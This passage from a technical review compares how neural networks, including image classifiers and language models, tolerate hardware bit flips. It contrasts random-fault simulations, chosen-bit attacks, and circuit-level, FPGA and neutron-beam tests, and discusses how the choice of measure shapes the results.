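That is good agreement for such a simple simulation, but the comparison covers only one small network, with no convolutional layers, at flip rates between roughly 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. VGG16's zero-loss rate is less than a thousandth of the lowest of those rates. The agreement may not hold for other memories either. In *MoRS*, Yüksel, Salami and colleagues (2021) found clustered faults in a different low-voltage memory, and simulating them as uniformly random flips gave accuracies up to 23 percentage points off the measured values.

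Whatmough and colleagues report that their chip stays accurate even when more than one weight read in ten has a timing error. This rate measures something different from the much lower fault rates tolerated in the Ares results. It counts reads with at least one late bit, and the chip detects those bits and sets them to zero.

### Why "no loss" is a fragile threshold

At almost any flip rate above zero, some flips will occasionally hit a bit that matters, so the true average loss is probably never exactly zero. A zero-loss threshold is therefore the rate at which the loss becomes too small to detect. That rate depends on the experiment, even though nobody has to choose how much accuracy to give up.

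A network's zero-loss rate depends partly on the size of the test set. If faults lower a digit reader's accuracy by 0.001 percentage points on average, it misreads an average of 0.1 more digits in a test of 10,000, which could easily go unnoticed, but ten more in a test of a million. Adding test images can therefore lower the zero-loss rate even though the network hasn't changed.

The number of fault patterns tested also matters. Reagen and colleagues used 150 random patterns at each flip rate when they tested the layers of LeNetFC. In LeNetCNN, a few unusually harmful patterns raised the average error. Such patterns can be rare: in *Rotated Robustness*, 26 of 500 random patterns ruined a language model, and most of the rest left it close to normal. At that frequency, a sample of 20 patterns would include no harmful ones about a third of the time, compared with about 1 time in 3,000 for a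 sample of 150.

The result also depends on which trained copy of a network is tested, as it did for the ResNet20 networks that Bolchini and colleagues compared. Pyne and colleagues, from the same Harvard group, trained 20 copies of a CIFAR-10 network with identical settings and different random starting points. Instead of requiring zero loss, they allowed the error to rise by 0.5% of its original value. This is still very strict, since a network that misclassifies 7.5% of images could make fewer than four extra mistakes in 10,000. At this threshold, the copies' tolerable flip rates differed by up to 4 times. When the team used the worst copy's error as the limit for all the copies, the rates differed by up to 16 times, because the better copies could lose more accuracy before reaching it.

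The copies agreed much better near the knee. All of them reached a 10% rise from that common starting error within a factor of 1.5 of the same flip rate. The knee therefore seems fairly stable across copies of a network design, while the zero-loss rate depends partly on the individual copy. This weakens the comparison between VGG16 and LeNetCNN, because their sevenfold gap in flips comes from one trained copy of each and isn't much larger than the differences Pyne and colleagues found within a single design.

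### What came after Ares

The 2018 results are now of historical interest, since the largest of the six networks is tiny beside current language models, but researchers continued to develop the tool. Pyne and colleagues rebuilt it for PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, and added the ability to inject faults during training and a choice of number formats. *NVMExplorer* (Pentecost, Hempstead and colleagues, 2021) extended the tool's fault injection to compare new kinds of memory chip. Its users can enter a simple error rate or a detailed fault model for one technology. The *Ares* software page of the Harvard Architecture, Circuits and Compilers group still links to the original code.

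Other groups have since built their own tools, including *MRFI* from Huang and colleagues in 2023. Flip rate is still used, but more cautiously. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) assumes independent flips at a fixed rate but calls this a first-order abstraction of real faults. Some of the newest tools count flips instead of using a rate. One of them, *TreeFI*, checks its estimates for a small CIFAR-10 network against a test of every possible activation fault, which is still infeasible for ImageNet. LLMFI, the language-model tool in *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), also injects a single flip per trial by default.

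## Average damage and worst damage: single-bit tests of nineteen networks, 2019

The Western Digital and Harvard teams both averaged over many random fault patterns, so a rare disastrous flip hardly affected their results. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) looked for such flips by flipping one bit at a time in 19 image classifiers and measuring how much accuracy fell each time. They were concerned about attackers, who can pick the most harmful bit, so an average would have been of little use to them.

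They scored each flip by its relative accuracy drop:

relative accuracy drop = (A0 − Af) / A0.

The relative drop equals one minus the robustness ratio, so a ratio of 0.75 is a relative drop of 0.25. A parameter (a weight or any other learned number) counted as vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits gave a relative drop above 0.1. In most of the networks, about half of the parameters were vulnerable.

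### Every bit in the small networks, a sample in the large ones

Eight of the networks classify MNIST digits and are small enough to test completely. Hong and colleagues flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and ran the full test set after each flip. The basic digit network has 21,840 parameters of 32 bits each, so it required 698,880 tests.

Testing VGG16, the largest network, in the same way would have taken about 942 days. For the six CIFAR-10 networks, the team therefore flipped only exponent bits and used a tenth of the test images. For the five ImageNet networks, they flipped only the top exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 parameters.

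| Network | Task | Parameters | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic digit network | MNIST | 21,840 | 50.2% |
| Same, with PReLU | MNIST | 21,843 | 99.2% |
| LeNet5 | MNIST | 61,706 | 46.8% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 2.5 million | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 61 million | 47.3% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 138 million | 42.1% |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 27 million | 40.8% |

A sample of 20,000 can estimate a share to within about a percentage point. Skipping the other bits can only miss vulnerable parameters, so the ImageNet shares are probably slightly low. Sampling is much less useful for finding the worst flip, because the VGG16 samples left out more than 99.9% of the network's parameters.

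### Why the share is about half

Flipping the top exponent bit of a typical weight does even more damage in 32-bit floating point than in the 16-bit format, because it multiplies the weight by 2^128. A weight of 0.15625, for example, becomes about 5 × 10^37. In the five networks where Hong and colleagues counted harmful flips by direction, every harmful flip changed a 0 to a 1.

Nearly every parameter has such a bit, but many parameters are not vulnerable, because most of these networks pass their activations through ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A huge positive weight usually produces a huge positive activation that swamps everything else, while a huge negative weight usually produces a negative value, which ReLU removes. When the team replaced ReLU with PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share rose from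 50.2% to 99.2%.

The share therefore depends mostly on the number format and the activation function. Doubling the width of the layers left it almost unchanged. Dropout and batch normalisation, two common training techniques, lowered it by at most 6.3 percentage points.

InceptionV3 has a low share of vulnerable parameters partly because some of its parameters matter only during training. Flipping their bits cannot affect the network's answers, but they still count in the total. When Hong and colleagues removed them, the vulnerable share rose from 40.8% to 46.5%, though the network's answers did not change.

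### One flip in sixty

The "at least one bit" rule strongly affects the headline figure. The basic digit network has 10,972 vulnerable parameters, half of the total, but the team counted only 11,019 harmful flips in its sign and exponent bits, where almost all the damage occurs. That is 1.6% of the 698,880 possible flips, or about one in 63. A typical vulnerable parameter has only one harmful bit out of 32.

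Hong and colleagues make the same conversion for VGG16. They divide its vulnerable share of 42.1% by 32 and get about a 1.3% chance that a random flip does serious harm. The estimate is conservative because it assumes that only the top exponent bit matters.

The 0.1 cut-off has less influence. Raising it to 0.5 lowers LeNet5's vulnerable share from 47% to about 40%. In three of the ImageNet networks, the share stays near 50% even with a cut-off of 0.8, so most harmful flips in those networks destroy most of their accuracy.

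The cut-off corresponds to different amounts of damage in different networks. LeNet5 starts at 98.8% accuracy, so a relative drop of 0.1 lowers its accuracy by 9.9 percentage points and multiplies its mistakes by more than nine. AlexNet starts at 56.5% on ImageNet, so the same relative drop lowers its accuracy by 5.7 points and adds only 13% to its mistakes. A parameter whose worst flip removes 9% of the accuracy is not vulnerable by this definition, although Qin and colleagues would have failed the whole network at 5%.

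The 1.3% figure is the chance that a random flip causes harm. The probability that a device fails also depends on how often its memory produces flips, and where. Hong and colleagues simulated VGG16 on 12 memory setups, using error patterns that other researchers had recorded from real chips, and did 25 time-limited runs on each. The network's vulnerable share was 42% in every setup, but it lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in 24 of the 25 runs on the most error-prone memory and in one of the 25 on the least error-prone.

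### A loss of more than 90%

Hong and colleagues write in their introduction that all 19 networks contain a parameter that can cause a relative drop above 0.9, but in their abstract they claim this only for most of the networks.

The weaker version is easier to believe for CIFAR-10. Its ten classes contain equal numbers of images, so a network that gives the same answer every time is still right 10% of the time. The CIFAR-10 networks started with accuracies between 80% and 91%, so falling to 10% would be a relative drop of between 0.875 and 0.89. A network would have to do worse than guessing for its relative drop to exceed 0.9.

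ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a chance level of only 0.1%, so accuracy can fall much further. In one of the memory simulations, a single bit flip caused a relative accuracy drop of 0.9992 in VGG16.

### How other networks survive thousands of random flips

These results seem to clash with the tolerances from Western Digital. At the 95% threshold, the digit network there withstood about 63,000 random flips, and the CIFAR-10 network withstood about 890. (Hong and colleagues cite a figure of 2,600 corrupted parameters for CIFAR-10, which doesn't match the published tolerance without repair.)

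Part of the explanation is that an average and a worst case measure different things. Suppose that 1.3% of single flips reduce VGG16's accuracy to zero and the rest do nothing. A random flip then lowers accuracy by an average of 1.3% in relative terms, while the worst flip lowers it by 100%. An engineer who saw only the average would consider the network robust, even though an attacker could disable it by flipping just one of the bad bits.

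That cannot be the whole explanation, because at least one harmful flip becomes likely as the number of random flips grows. If 1.6% of flips are harmful, as in the basic digit network, the chance that n random flips include no harmful one is about 0.984^n. This chance falls to a half at 44 flips and to less than one in a million at 890. The digit network, stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, would almost never survive as many random flips as the Western Digital CIFAR-10 network did.

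The number format accounts for the rest. Qin and colleagues stored their weights in a fixed-range code, which cannot represent such enormous values. They rejected floating point because they expected it to leave networks with almost no robustness to memory errors, and the single-bit tests support that expectation.

### Capping activations and using smaller numbers

Hong and colleagues tried two ways to limit the damage. They first capped AlexNet's activations at 6 so that one enormous value could no longer dominate the others, which reduced the vulnerable share from 47.3% to 2.8%.

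But the cap also lowered the network's fault-free accuracy on ImageNet from 56.5% to 39.8%, because the team added it after training. That is a relative drop of 0.30, three times the loss that makes a parameter vulnerable. The share of vulnerable parameters does not reflect this drop, because it is measured against the capped network's own fault-free accuracy. A flip that leaves the capped network at 36% accuracy therefore counts as harmless, although the threshold for the original network is 50.9%.

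The team got better results by setting each layer's cap at the largest activation they had observed there in normal use. AlexNet kept its full accuracy, and its vulnerable share fell to 5.3%. For VGG16, the same method cut the share from 41% to 12%, also with no loss of accuracy.

The second protection was to store the parameters as 8-bit integers, which limits how far one flip can move them. The share of LeNet5's parameters that were vulnerable fell from 49% to zero, and the network stayed 99% accurate. Because the team tested every bit, this result shows that no single flip lowers the network's accuracy by more than a tenth, though several flips together still might.

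### Thirteen chosen flips

In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 image classifier with compact integer weights from 69.8% to 0.1%, the chance level on ImageNet, by flipping 13 well-chosen bits out of 93 million. When they flipped 100 bits at random, accuracy fell by less than 1%.

Researchers often report a result like this as a worst-case flip count, the number of chosen flips needed to bring accuracy down to a stated level. It differs from the flip counts for random faults in the Ares experiments, which estimate an average and may rise or fall as more patterns are tested. A search for harmful bits only shows that a certain set of flips is enough, so the smallest sufficient number for this ResNet-18 is 13 or fewer. Proving that 12 flips could never be enough would require ruling out about 10^87 sets of 12 bits.

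A better search can only lower the worst-case count, sometimes by a lot. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* cites a network with one-bit weights whose designers reported that breaking it took 541 flips. A later search broke it with 35. One network may have a higher worst-case count than another only because nobody has searched it as thoroughly.

### The worst error under 320 flips

In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz and colleagues instead fixed the number of chosen bit flips and reported the highest classification error those flips could cause. Their CIFAR-10 networks have about 5.5 million 8-bit weights, or 44 million bits.

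One of these networks was trained with its weights confined to a narrow range, which makes its output depend on more of them. Without faults, it misclassified about 5.4% of images. Flipping 1% of its bits at random, about 440,000 flips, raised the average error to 7.18%. With 320 deliberately chosen flips, the error reached 60.76%.

The random figure is an average over 50 patterns, while the other is the worst result from 80 searches. This difference probably matters little here, because results for a similar network varied between random patterns with a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point. Even an unlucky random pattern would be far from 60%.

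The result also depended heavily on the search method. An older method, also with 320 flips, raised the same network's error only to 24.96%. A team that used only that method would have reported that the network stays about 75% accurate under attack, when 320 flips can reduce its accuracy to about 39%. The 60.76% error may also understate the worst case, since a better search might find more damaging flips.

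Stutz and colleagues compared four ways of training the network. The figures are the worst errors they found:

| Chosen flips | Ordinary training | Narrow weights | Narrow weights, random flips in training | Narrow weights, chosen flips in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 91.18% | 20.48% | 14.66% | 15.20% |
| 320 | 91.18% | 60.76% | 33.86% | 26.22% |
| 480 | 91.18% | 79.12% | 54.24% | 55.06% |
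| 640 | 91.18% | 83.93% | 80.36% | 77.43% |

At 320 flips, training with chosen flips looks clearly better than training with random ones. At 160 and 480 flips, training with random flips is slightly ahead, by no more than a percentage point. Reporting only the 320-flip result would suggest that chosen flips have a consistent advantage.

Training with random flips also protected the network against deliberately chosen ones, which surprised the team. They suggest this is because the training used about 880,000 flips at a time, compared with a few hundred in the attacks. Random and worst-case tolerance can therefore improve together, even when the two figures are very far apart.

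### Newer counts, including language models

Later studies have found that similarly small numbers of bit flips can badly damage many kinds of model. *BitFlipScope* (2025), a method for locating and repairing corrupted parameters in language models, cites tests of 11 network designs in which 2 to 24 chosen flips were enough to do this. MobileNetV2 lost more than 75% of its accuracy after 2 flips, while a ResNet needed more than 20. It also cites an 8-bit version of the language model LLaMA3 8B whose accuracy fell from 67.3% to 0% after 3 flips.

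These counts are hard to compare because the studies stop at different levels of damage, such as a loss of 75%, a fall to the chance level or a fall to zero. A network may reach one of these levels many flips before another.

Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, used the chance level as the endpoint for all ten of their models, including four language models. Between 81.5% and 100% of runs reached it, depending on the model, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips. They did not look for the most harmful individual bits, so fewer flips would probably be enough.

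Their results also show why the perfect score of the 8-bit LeNet5 does not extend to every 8-bit model. Many keep a few parameters in a more precise format. In a ResNet18, one random flip lowered accuracy by a median of 0 percentage points when it hit an 8-bit weight and 75 when it hit a high-precision parameter. In some of the image and audio networks, the 8-bit numbers held as much as 99.8% of the bits. If flipping any one of the other 0.2% lowered accuracy by 75 points, a random flip anywhere in the model would lower it by only 0.15 points on average.

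The gap between the usual result and the worst one is even wider in *Rotated Robustness*, which tested 500 random fault patterns on a small language model, OPT-125M. At a flip rate of 3 in 10,000, each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits in the tested layers, which have about 85 million 8-bit weights. Perplexity passed 100, the threshold for catastrophic failure, in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst one.

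A single flip was enough to cause some of those failures, but a rough calculation suggests that such fatal bits are rare. If every failure came from one fatal bit, a failure rate of 5.2% with 200,000 flips means that each random flip had about a 1 in 4 million chance of being fatal, or around 180 fatal bits among 680 million. In the basic digit network that Hong and colleagues tested, about 1 flip in 63 was harmful. The two studies define harm differently, but the chance that a random flip does harm differs by a factor of about 60,000, even though one flip is enough to harm either network in the worst case.

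## When simulation and hardware disagree: Thales and later hardware tests

The experiments so far flip bits in a network's numbers and usually give every bit the same chance of being hit. That is reasonable for faults in memory, and the Ares simulations came within about 12% of a real chip when only its weight memory failed. But many processors protect their memory with error-correcting codes, so the remaining faults are mostly in the logic, including flip-flops, small circuits that hold a value from one clock cycle to the next. In *Thales*, Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) argued that flipping software bits at random is a poor way to simulate faults in these circuits.

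Thales defines resiliency accuracy as a network's average accuracy after a transient fault hits a flip-flop. Dividing it by the fault-free accuracy gives a robustness ratio for single faults.

### Two ways to average

The direct method is to simulate the whole circuit, flip each flip-flop in turn and average the results. This is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than running the network in software. Common tools therefore flip bits in the weights and activations and take a plain mean:

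usual resiliency accuracy = (1 / N) × Σ A(j),

where N is the number of fault sites in the software model and A(j) is the accuracy with a fault at site j. Tyagi and colleagues replace it with a weighted sum:

resiliency accuracy = Σ p(j) × A(j),

where p(j) is the probability that a fault somewhere in the hardware lands on site j. The probabilities add up to 1. If they are all equal, the two formulas give the same answer.

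Suppose a network has only three fault sites. The figures are invented.

| Fault site | Accuracy under the fault | p(j) on chip 1 | p(j) on chip 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in an early layer | 50% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weight in a late layer | 80% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Activation | 80% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The plain mean is 70% for any chip. The weighted sum is 0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.1 × 80 = 56% on chip 1 and 77% on chip 2. The plain mean can therefore be too high or too low, and the same network can have a different resiliency accuracy on each chip.

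### Why some values receive more faults

Tyagi and colleagues picture a grid with a row for each flip-flop and a column for each clock cycle. A transient fault is a pin dropped on the grid at random. A value that stays in a flip-flop for many cycles covers many squares, so the pin is more likely to hit it. If all flip-flops are equally prone to faults and always in use, the probability for one weight or activation is

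p(j) = (layer's share of the running time) × (share of flip-flops that hold this type of value) ÷ (number of such values in the layer).

In the test accelerator, 30.56% of the flip-flops hold weights. If a layer has 1,000 weights and takes 10% of the running time, each weight would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being hit. In a layer with a million weights that takes 1% of the time, the chance would be about 3 in a billion, or 10,000 times lower. A tool that picks weights uniformly would run nearly all its tests on the second layer. Real networks also show large differences. In YOLOv3, which finds objects in photographs, a weight in the first convolutional layer is about 60 times as likely to be hit as one in the twelfth.

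Hardware also changes A(j), because a fault may not reach every output that depends on the flipped value. *FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) works out how far faults spread in NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator design. A weight held beside the multipliers is used for at most 16 outputs before the chip loads it again, so a flip there corrupts at most 16 outputs. Flipping the same weight in software corrupts every output that uses it, which in a convolutional layer means a whole output channel. A hardware fault spreads that far only if it strikes before the weight reaches the on-chip memory.

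Some flip-flops store control values, such as the size of a layer or the next memory address to read, that have no counterpart in the software model. These global control flip-flops make up 11.3% of NVDLA's total. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* gives another example, a bit flip in the counter that tells a processor which instruction comes next. Flipping weights and activations can't reproduce such a fault.

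### Checking the estimate against the circuit

Tyagi and colleagues checked their calculated probabilities by simulating a small convolutional layer at the circuit level. They injected faults into every bit of every flip-flop in every cycle, which required over 2.6 billion injections and took 216,000 processor-hours. They also sampled faults in layers from four real networks. The calculated and simulated probabilities for each type of flip-flop had a correlation of 0.9998.

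They then tested the accuracy estimate itself on two whole networks:

| Network | Circuit simulation | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CifarNet | 93.1% | 92.4% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 88.4% | 87.0% | 1.6% |

This check is much weaker because it used only 20 images. The estimates also relied on the circuit simulation for how busy the hardware was. CifarNet kept only 26% of the flip-flops in use on average, and a fault in an idle flip-flop has no effect. Assuming that the hardware was always fully busy raised the errors to 4.3% and 6.4% and made both estimates too pessimistic.

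### From 0.7% to 11.4%

A single fault lowered AlexNet's accuracy by an average of 0.7% by the usual method and 11.4% by the weighted method. YOLOv3's accuracy fell by 1.2% and 8.2%, respectively. AlexNet was therefore more tolerant than YOLOv3 by the usual method but less tolerant by the weighted one.

Most of the increase comes from faults in the control circuits. When Tyagi and colleagues assumed that global control circuits never fail, every network's accuracy was slightly higher than under the usual method. The weighting and the limited spread of faults therefore make the networks look slightly more robust, but the control faults more than cancel this effect.

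The formula sets accuracy to zero for a control fault because such a fault usually crashes the accelerator. Global control contains 11.3% of the flip-flops, so a network that is 90% accurate would lose about 10 percentage points from these faults alone, close to AlexNet's whole drop.

This scoring may also explain why the networks changed places. If a share c of faults scores zero, the accuracy drop from those faults is c × A0, so a network with a higher starting score loses more points. When the 90% network loses 10 points, a network that starts at 60 would lose under 7. Detection scores on YOLOv3's test set are usually well below AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tyagi and colleagues instead argue that object detection is more tolerant, since a slightly misplaced box still counts as correct. That may be part of the reason, but the robustness ratio would be a fairer comparison because the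 control faults would lower it by the same share for both networks.

The 11.4% may also be too high because it appears to come from the version of the formula that assumes the hardware is fully busy. That version's estimates were too pessimistic for both networks in the validation.

### Should a crash count as zero?

There are good reasons to include crashes in an estimate of how often a system fails its user. If a car needs an answer when its hardware accelerator has crashed, getting none is no better than getting a wrong one. Leaving crashes out would also improve a chip's score when it crashes on difficult faults.

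But a crash is easier to deal with than a wrong answer, because other equipment can detect it. A watchdog timer, which restarts a program that stops responding, may restore the system in time for the next image. A confident misclassification gives the user no warning. A score of zero is also below chance accuracy, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

Most control faults may not cause crashes. He et al. injected 60,000 faults into a circuit simulation of NVDLA, and only 72 made it time out. Subtracting their other counts leaves about 1,600 global control faults that disturbed a layer's output or stopped the run. About 96% of these let the chip finish, though most of the finished runs still gave a wrong final answer. On the accelerator that Tyagi et al. simulated, between 4.8% and 7.1% of all faults caused crashes, depending on the network. That is at least 40 times the rate in the NVDLA test, so the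 right allowance for crashes depends heavily on the chip.

Other researchers leave control faults out. Vinck and colleagues assume that the hardware protects its control circuits, and note that most of an accelerator's area is devoted to data. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), a radiation test of a network that communicates in pulses, used three copies of the communication and configuration circuits so that a majority vote could overrule a faulty one. Both choices suit a study of the network itself, but the results apply only to devices with similar protection.

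It would be more useful to report the share of faults that cause a crash, c, separately from the average accuracy of the runs that finish, a. With crashes scored as zero, resiliency accuracy is (1 − c) × a. In the CifarNet test, c was 6.86% and resiliency accuracy was 93.05%, so the finished runs must have averaged 99.9% accuracy, and nearly all of the loss came from crashes. A reader who saw only the 93.05% might try to make the network more robust, even though the problem was in the chip's control circuits.

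### Failures per billion hours

Resiliency accuracy starts from the assumption that a fault has happened. Safety engineers also need to know how often faults cause failures, and they measure this in failures in time (FIT), the expected number of failures in a billion hours of operation. Roughly,

failure rate = faults per billion hours × probability that a fault causes a failure.

He and colleagues estimated 9.5 failures per billion hours for a YOLO network on the NVDLA accelerator, counting a crash or a change of more than 10% in the detection score as a failure. At that rate, a million cars each driving an hour a day would have about one failure every three and a half months. They estimated that the car safety standard allows fewer than 0.2 failures per billion hours for the accelerator's flip-flops. They also found that simple single-bit injection in software could understate the failure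 rate by a factor of up to 25.

A failure rate depends on how failure is defined. Tyagi and colleagues compared resiliency accuracy with the failure rate in ten networks from an automated design search. When a failure meant losing more than 20% accuracy, the correlation was −0.90, so networks with higher resiliency accuracy nearly always failed less often. With a threshold of 40%, the correlation was only −0.53, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of ten networks.

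The weaker agreement makes sense, because the threshold discards information that the average keeps. Suppose 1% of faults lower one network's accuracy by 50 points, and 2% of faults lower another's by 25 points. Both lose half a point on average. At the 20% threshold the second network fails twice as often as the first, but at 40% it never fails.

The choice of measure can also affect which network gets built. Tyagi and colleagues ran their design search once to optimise the usual measure and once to optimise their own. The four best designs from the second search had 9.0% higher resiliency accuracy on average. The comparison favours the second search, because the team judged both sets of designs by the measure that search had optimised, but it does show that the two measures lead to different designs.

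### Fourteen networks on one board

*Thales* relies on simulated circuits. Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025), in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, injected faults into a working Kria KV260 board. The wiring of the board's reconfigurable chip depends on bits in a configuration memory. Flipping one of those bits changes the circuit itself until the memory is reloaded.

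The team ran 14 ImageNet classifiers on an accelerator built from this chip. They tried the same 5,000 configuration faults on each network, with 500 test images per fault, and compared the results with ordinary software injection:

| Effect of one fault | Board | Software, weights | Software, activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Only confidence scores change | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
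| Up to 10% of predictions change | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| More than 10% change | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| Crash | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |

Fault effects varied widely from network to network in software, but all 14 networks had nearly the same mix of outcomes on the board. A designer who chose the most robust network in software would therefore have gained little. Buccellato and colleagues conclude that fault effects on this accelerator depend mainly on the hardware.

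The number format may account for some of the difference. The software tests used 32-bit floating-point numbers, while the board used 8-bit integers, which are less fragile. Software tests of the 8-bit versions might also have shown smaller differences between the networks.

The team also concludes that software injection underestimates the impact of faults. This is true if only faults that have some effect are counted, since about 98% of those on the board changed a prediction or caused a crash, compared with 50% for weight flips. The result reverses when every injected fault is counted, because the board's figure falls to 14% while the figure for weight flips stays at 50%. Many configuration bits control nothing the accelerator uses, so flipping them is harmless. These percentages are not failure rates, which also depend on how many bits of each kind the device has and how often they flip.

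### Electromagnetic pulses and number formats

Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, used electromagnetic pulses to corrupt a real 4-megabyte memory chip that had no error correction. They tested four image classifiers, each in four formats (32-bit floats, 16-bit floats, 8-bit integers and 4-bit integers). They loaded one 4-megabyte piece of a network at a time, fired a single pulse, read the damaged data back and ran the network with it on an ordinary graphics processor. This gave 352 damaged networks.

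Nearly all the floating-point versions fell to about chance accuracy, 0.1%. The integer versions did better, although damage to the first layers ruined their accuracy too. With 8-bit integers, VGG-11 kept an accuracy of 68.1% when the pulse hit its middle layers, almost the same as without faults.

The experiment had no matching simulation, so it can't show whether simulation would rank the 16 versions in the same order as hardware. Its main result agrees with earlier simulations, in which floating-point networks were far more fragile than integer ones. The mechanism is also similar, as the pulses often set whole bytes to all or nearly all 1s, and in one piece of ResNet-18 the largest weights went from about 1 to more than 10^38.

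The finer comparisons are less reliable because each pulse hit a different share of each network. A 4-megabyte piece is about a third of ResNet-18 in 8-bit form but only about 3% of VGG-11. The same piece is also twice as large a share of a network in 4-bit form as in 8-bit form, which may explain some of the 8-bit format's advantage. The floats' poor result is harder to attribute to the share exposed, since VGG-11 in 32-bit form collapsed when less than 1% of it was exposed.

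The damage followed a regular pattern across the memory addresses and did not look like independent random flips. The pattern stayed the same over several days, so the 352 networks mostly show the effects of one pattern in different places. The pulses hit only stored weights, so the experiment does not test Tyagi and colleagues' findings on flip-flops and control circuits.

### Neutron beams

In a beam test, researchers place a working processor in a stream of neutrons similar to those from cosmic rays but many millions of times more intense. The neutrons can strike any part of the chip, including circuits that injection tools can't reach. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) notes that beam tests are more realistic than simulation but reveal little about how a fault spreads inside the chip.

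In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) irradiated two kinds of Nvidia graphics processor running image networks. Crashes were more common than silent errors in every configuration. Where the team could switch error correction on and off, error correction reduced silent errors by only 14% to 22% and did not reduce those that changed the network's answer. This supports the focus on logic in *Thales*, since error correction had already dealt with most memory faults.

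One neutron often corrupted several results at once. These processors run calculations in groups of 32, and a fault in a shared circuit can corrupt the whole group. The team therefore added three kinds of simulated fault to the usual single-bit flip: a random value in one result, random values across a group, and zeros across a group. Faults from this mixture changed YOLOv3's detections 3.5 times as often as single flips did for 16-bit numbers, and 8.7 times as often for 32-bit numbers. The mixture also roughly matched the beam results for how many silent errors were serious.

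Single-bit simulation even ranks the two formats in the wrong order. It changed the network's output in 9.3% of trials with 16-bit numbers and 2.9% with 32-bit numbers, but in the beam the 16-bit version had fewer silent errors per hour. The 16-bit version uses less of the chip, so fewer neutrons hit something that matters, but that isn't enough to explain the reversal. The team's tests of plain matrix multiplication suggest that the 32-bit version receives twice as many faults. If so, its single-flip figure doubles to 5.8, which is still lower than 9.3. With the mixed faults, the output changed in 27.6% of trials for 16-bit and 25.7% for 32-bit. Doubling the 32-bit figure gives 51.4, so the 16-bit version comes out ahead, as it did in the beam.

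Permanent defects also produce more than single flips. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated stuck-at faults in the logic gates of an Nvidia data-centre processor. About half of the corrupted values were set to zero. Among most of the rest, single-bit flips made up less than 40%, and exponent bits changed less often than fraction bits. A uniform single-bit test therefore has too few multi-bit errors and too many exponent flips, which do the most damage in floating point. It could make a network look too robust or too fragile, depending on which of these two differences has the larger effect.

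Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), a different group led by the same researcher, compared two networks at three levels of realism. In *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, they built DieHardNet, a hardened version of ResNet44 that caps its activations, filters out invalid numbers and is trained with simulated faults.

| Test | Measure | Ordinary network | DieHardNet | Advantage |
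|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in layer outputs, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy drop | 18.2 points | 5.92 points | 3.1 times |
| Faults in processor instructions, CIFAR-10 | Faults that change the prediction | 10.65% | 0.10% | 106 times |
| Neutron beam, older processor | Relative rate of changed predictions | 3.53 | 1.00 | 3.5 times |
| Neutron beam, newer processor, error correction off | Relative rate of changed predictions | 1.19 | 1.00 | 1.2 times |
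| Neutron beam, newer processor, error correction on | Relative rate of changed predictions | 2.7 | 1.00 | 2.7 times |

DieHardNet did better in every comparison, but the size of its lead was inconsistent. The 106-fold advantage is especially uncertain because 0.10% of 2,000 injections is only two faults.

The lead is smaller on the newer processor partly because of the protection itself. The filter for invalid numbers increased the use of registers, the processor's fastest storage, by 16%. With error correction off, neutrons therefore had more unprotected data to hit, and silent errors that left the prediction unchanged rose by about a third. A simulation that injects one fault per run into each network can't show this effect, because both networks receive the same number of faults.

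## The ratio applied to language models: thirteen million injections, 2025

An image classifier has one obvious score, its accuracy. A language model answers questions, solves arithmetic problems, translates and summarises, and researchers score each of these tasks differently. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, put all these scores on one chart by dividing each by its fault-free value:

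normalised performance = score under faults / fault-free score.

When the score is accuracy, this is the robustness ratio, which equals one minus the relative accuracy drop that Hong and colleagues used. Sun and colleagues applied the same division to scores that measure how closely a text matches a reference text.

### One fault per answer

The team tested three general-purpose models with seven or eight billion weights each (Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B) and a few others, including some tuned for translation or summarising.

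| Task | Test sets | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande, HellaSwag | Accuracy |
| School mathematics | GSM8K | Accuracy of the final answer |
| German to English translation | WMT16 | BLEU and chrF++, overlap with a reference translation |
| Summarising | XLSum | ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, overlap with a reference summary |
| Questions about a passage | SQuAD v2 | Exact match, and F1 for partial overlap |

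The study covered three kinds of fault: one flipped bit in a computed value, two flipped bits in a computed value, and two flipped bits in a stored weight. It left out single flips in weights because error-correcting codes repair those. Each run had one fault, at a random place in the linear layers, which do most of a language model's arithmetic. The study ran each multiple-choice and mathematics question 1,000 times. In total, it used over 13 million injections and about 4,800 hours of processor time.

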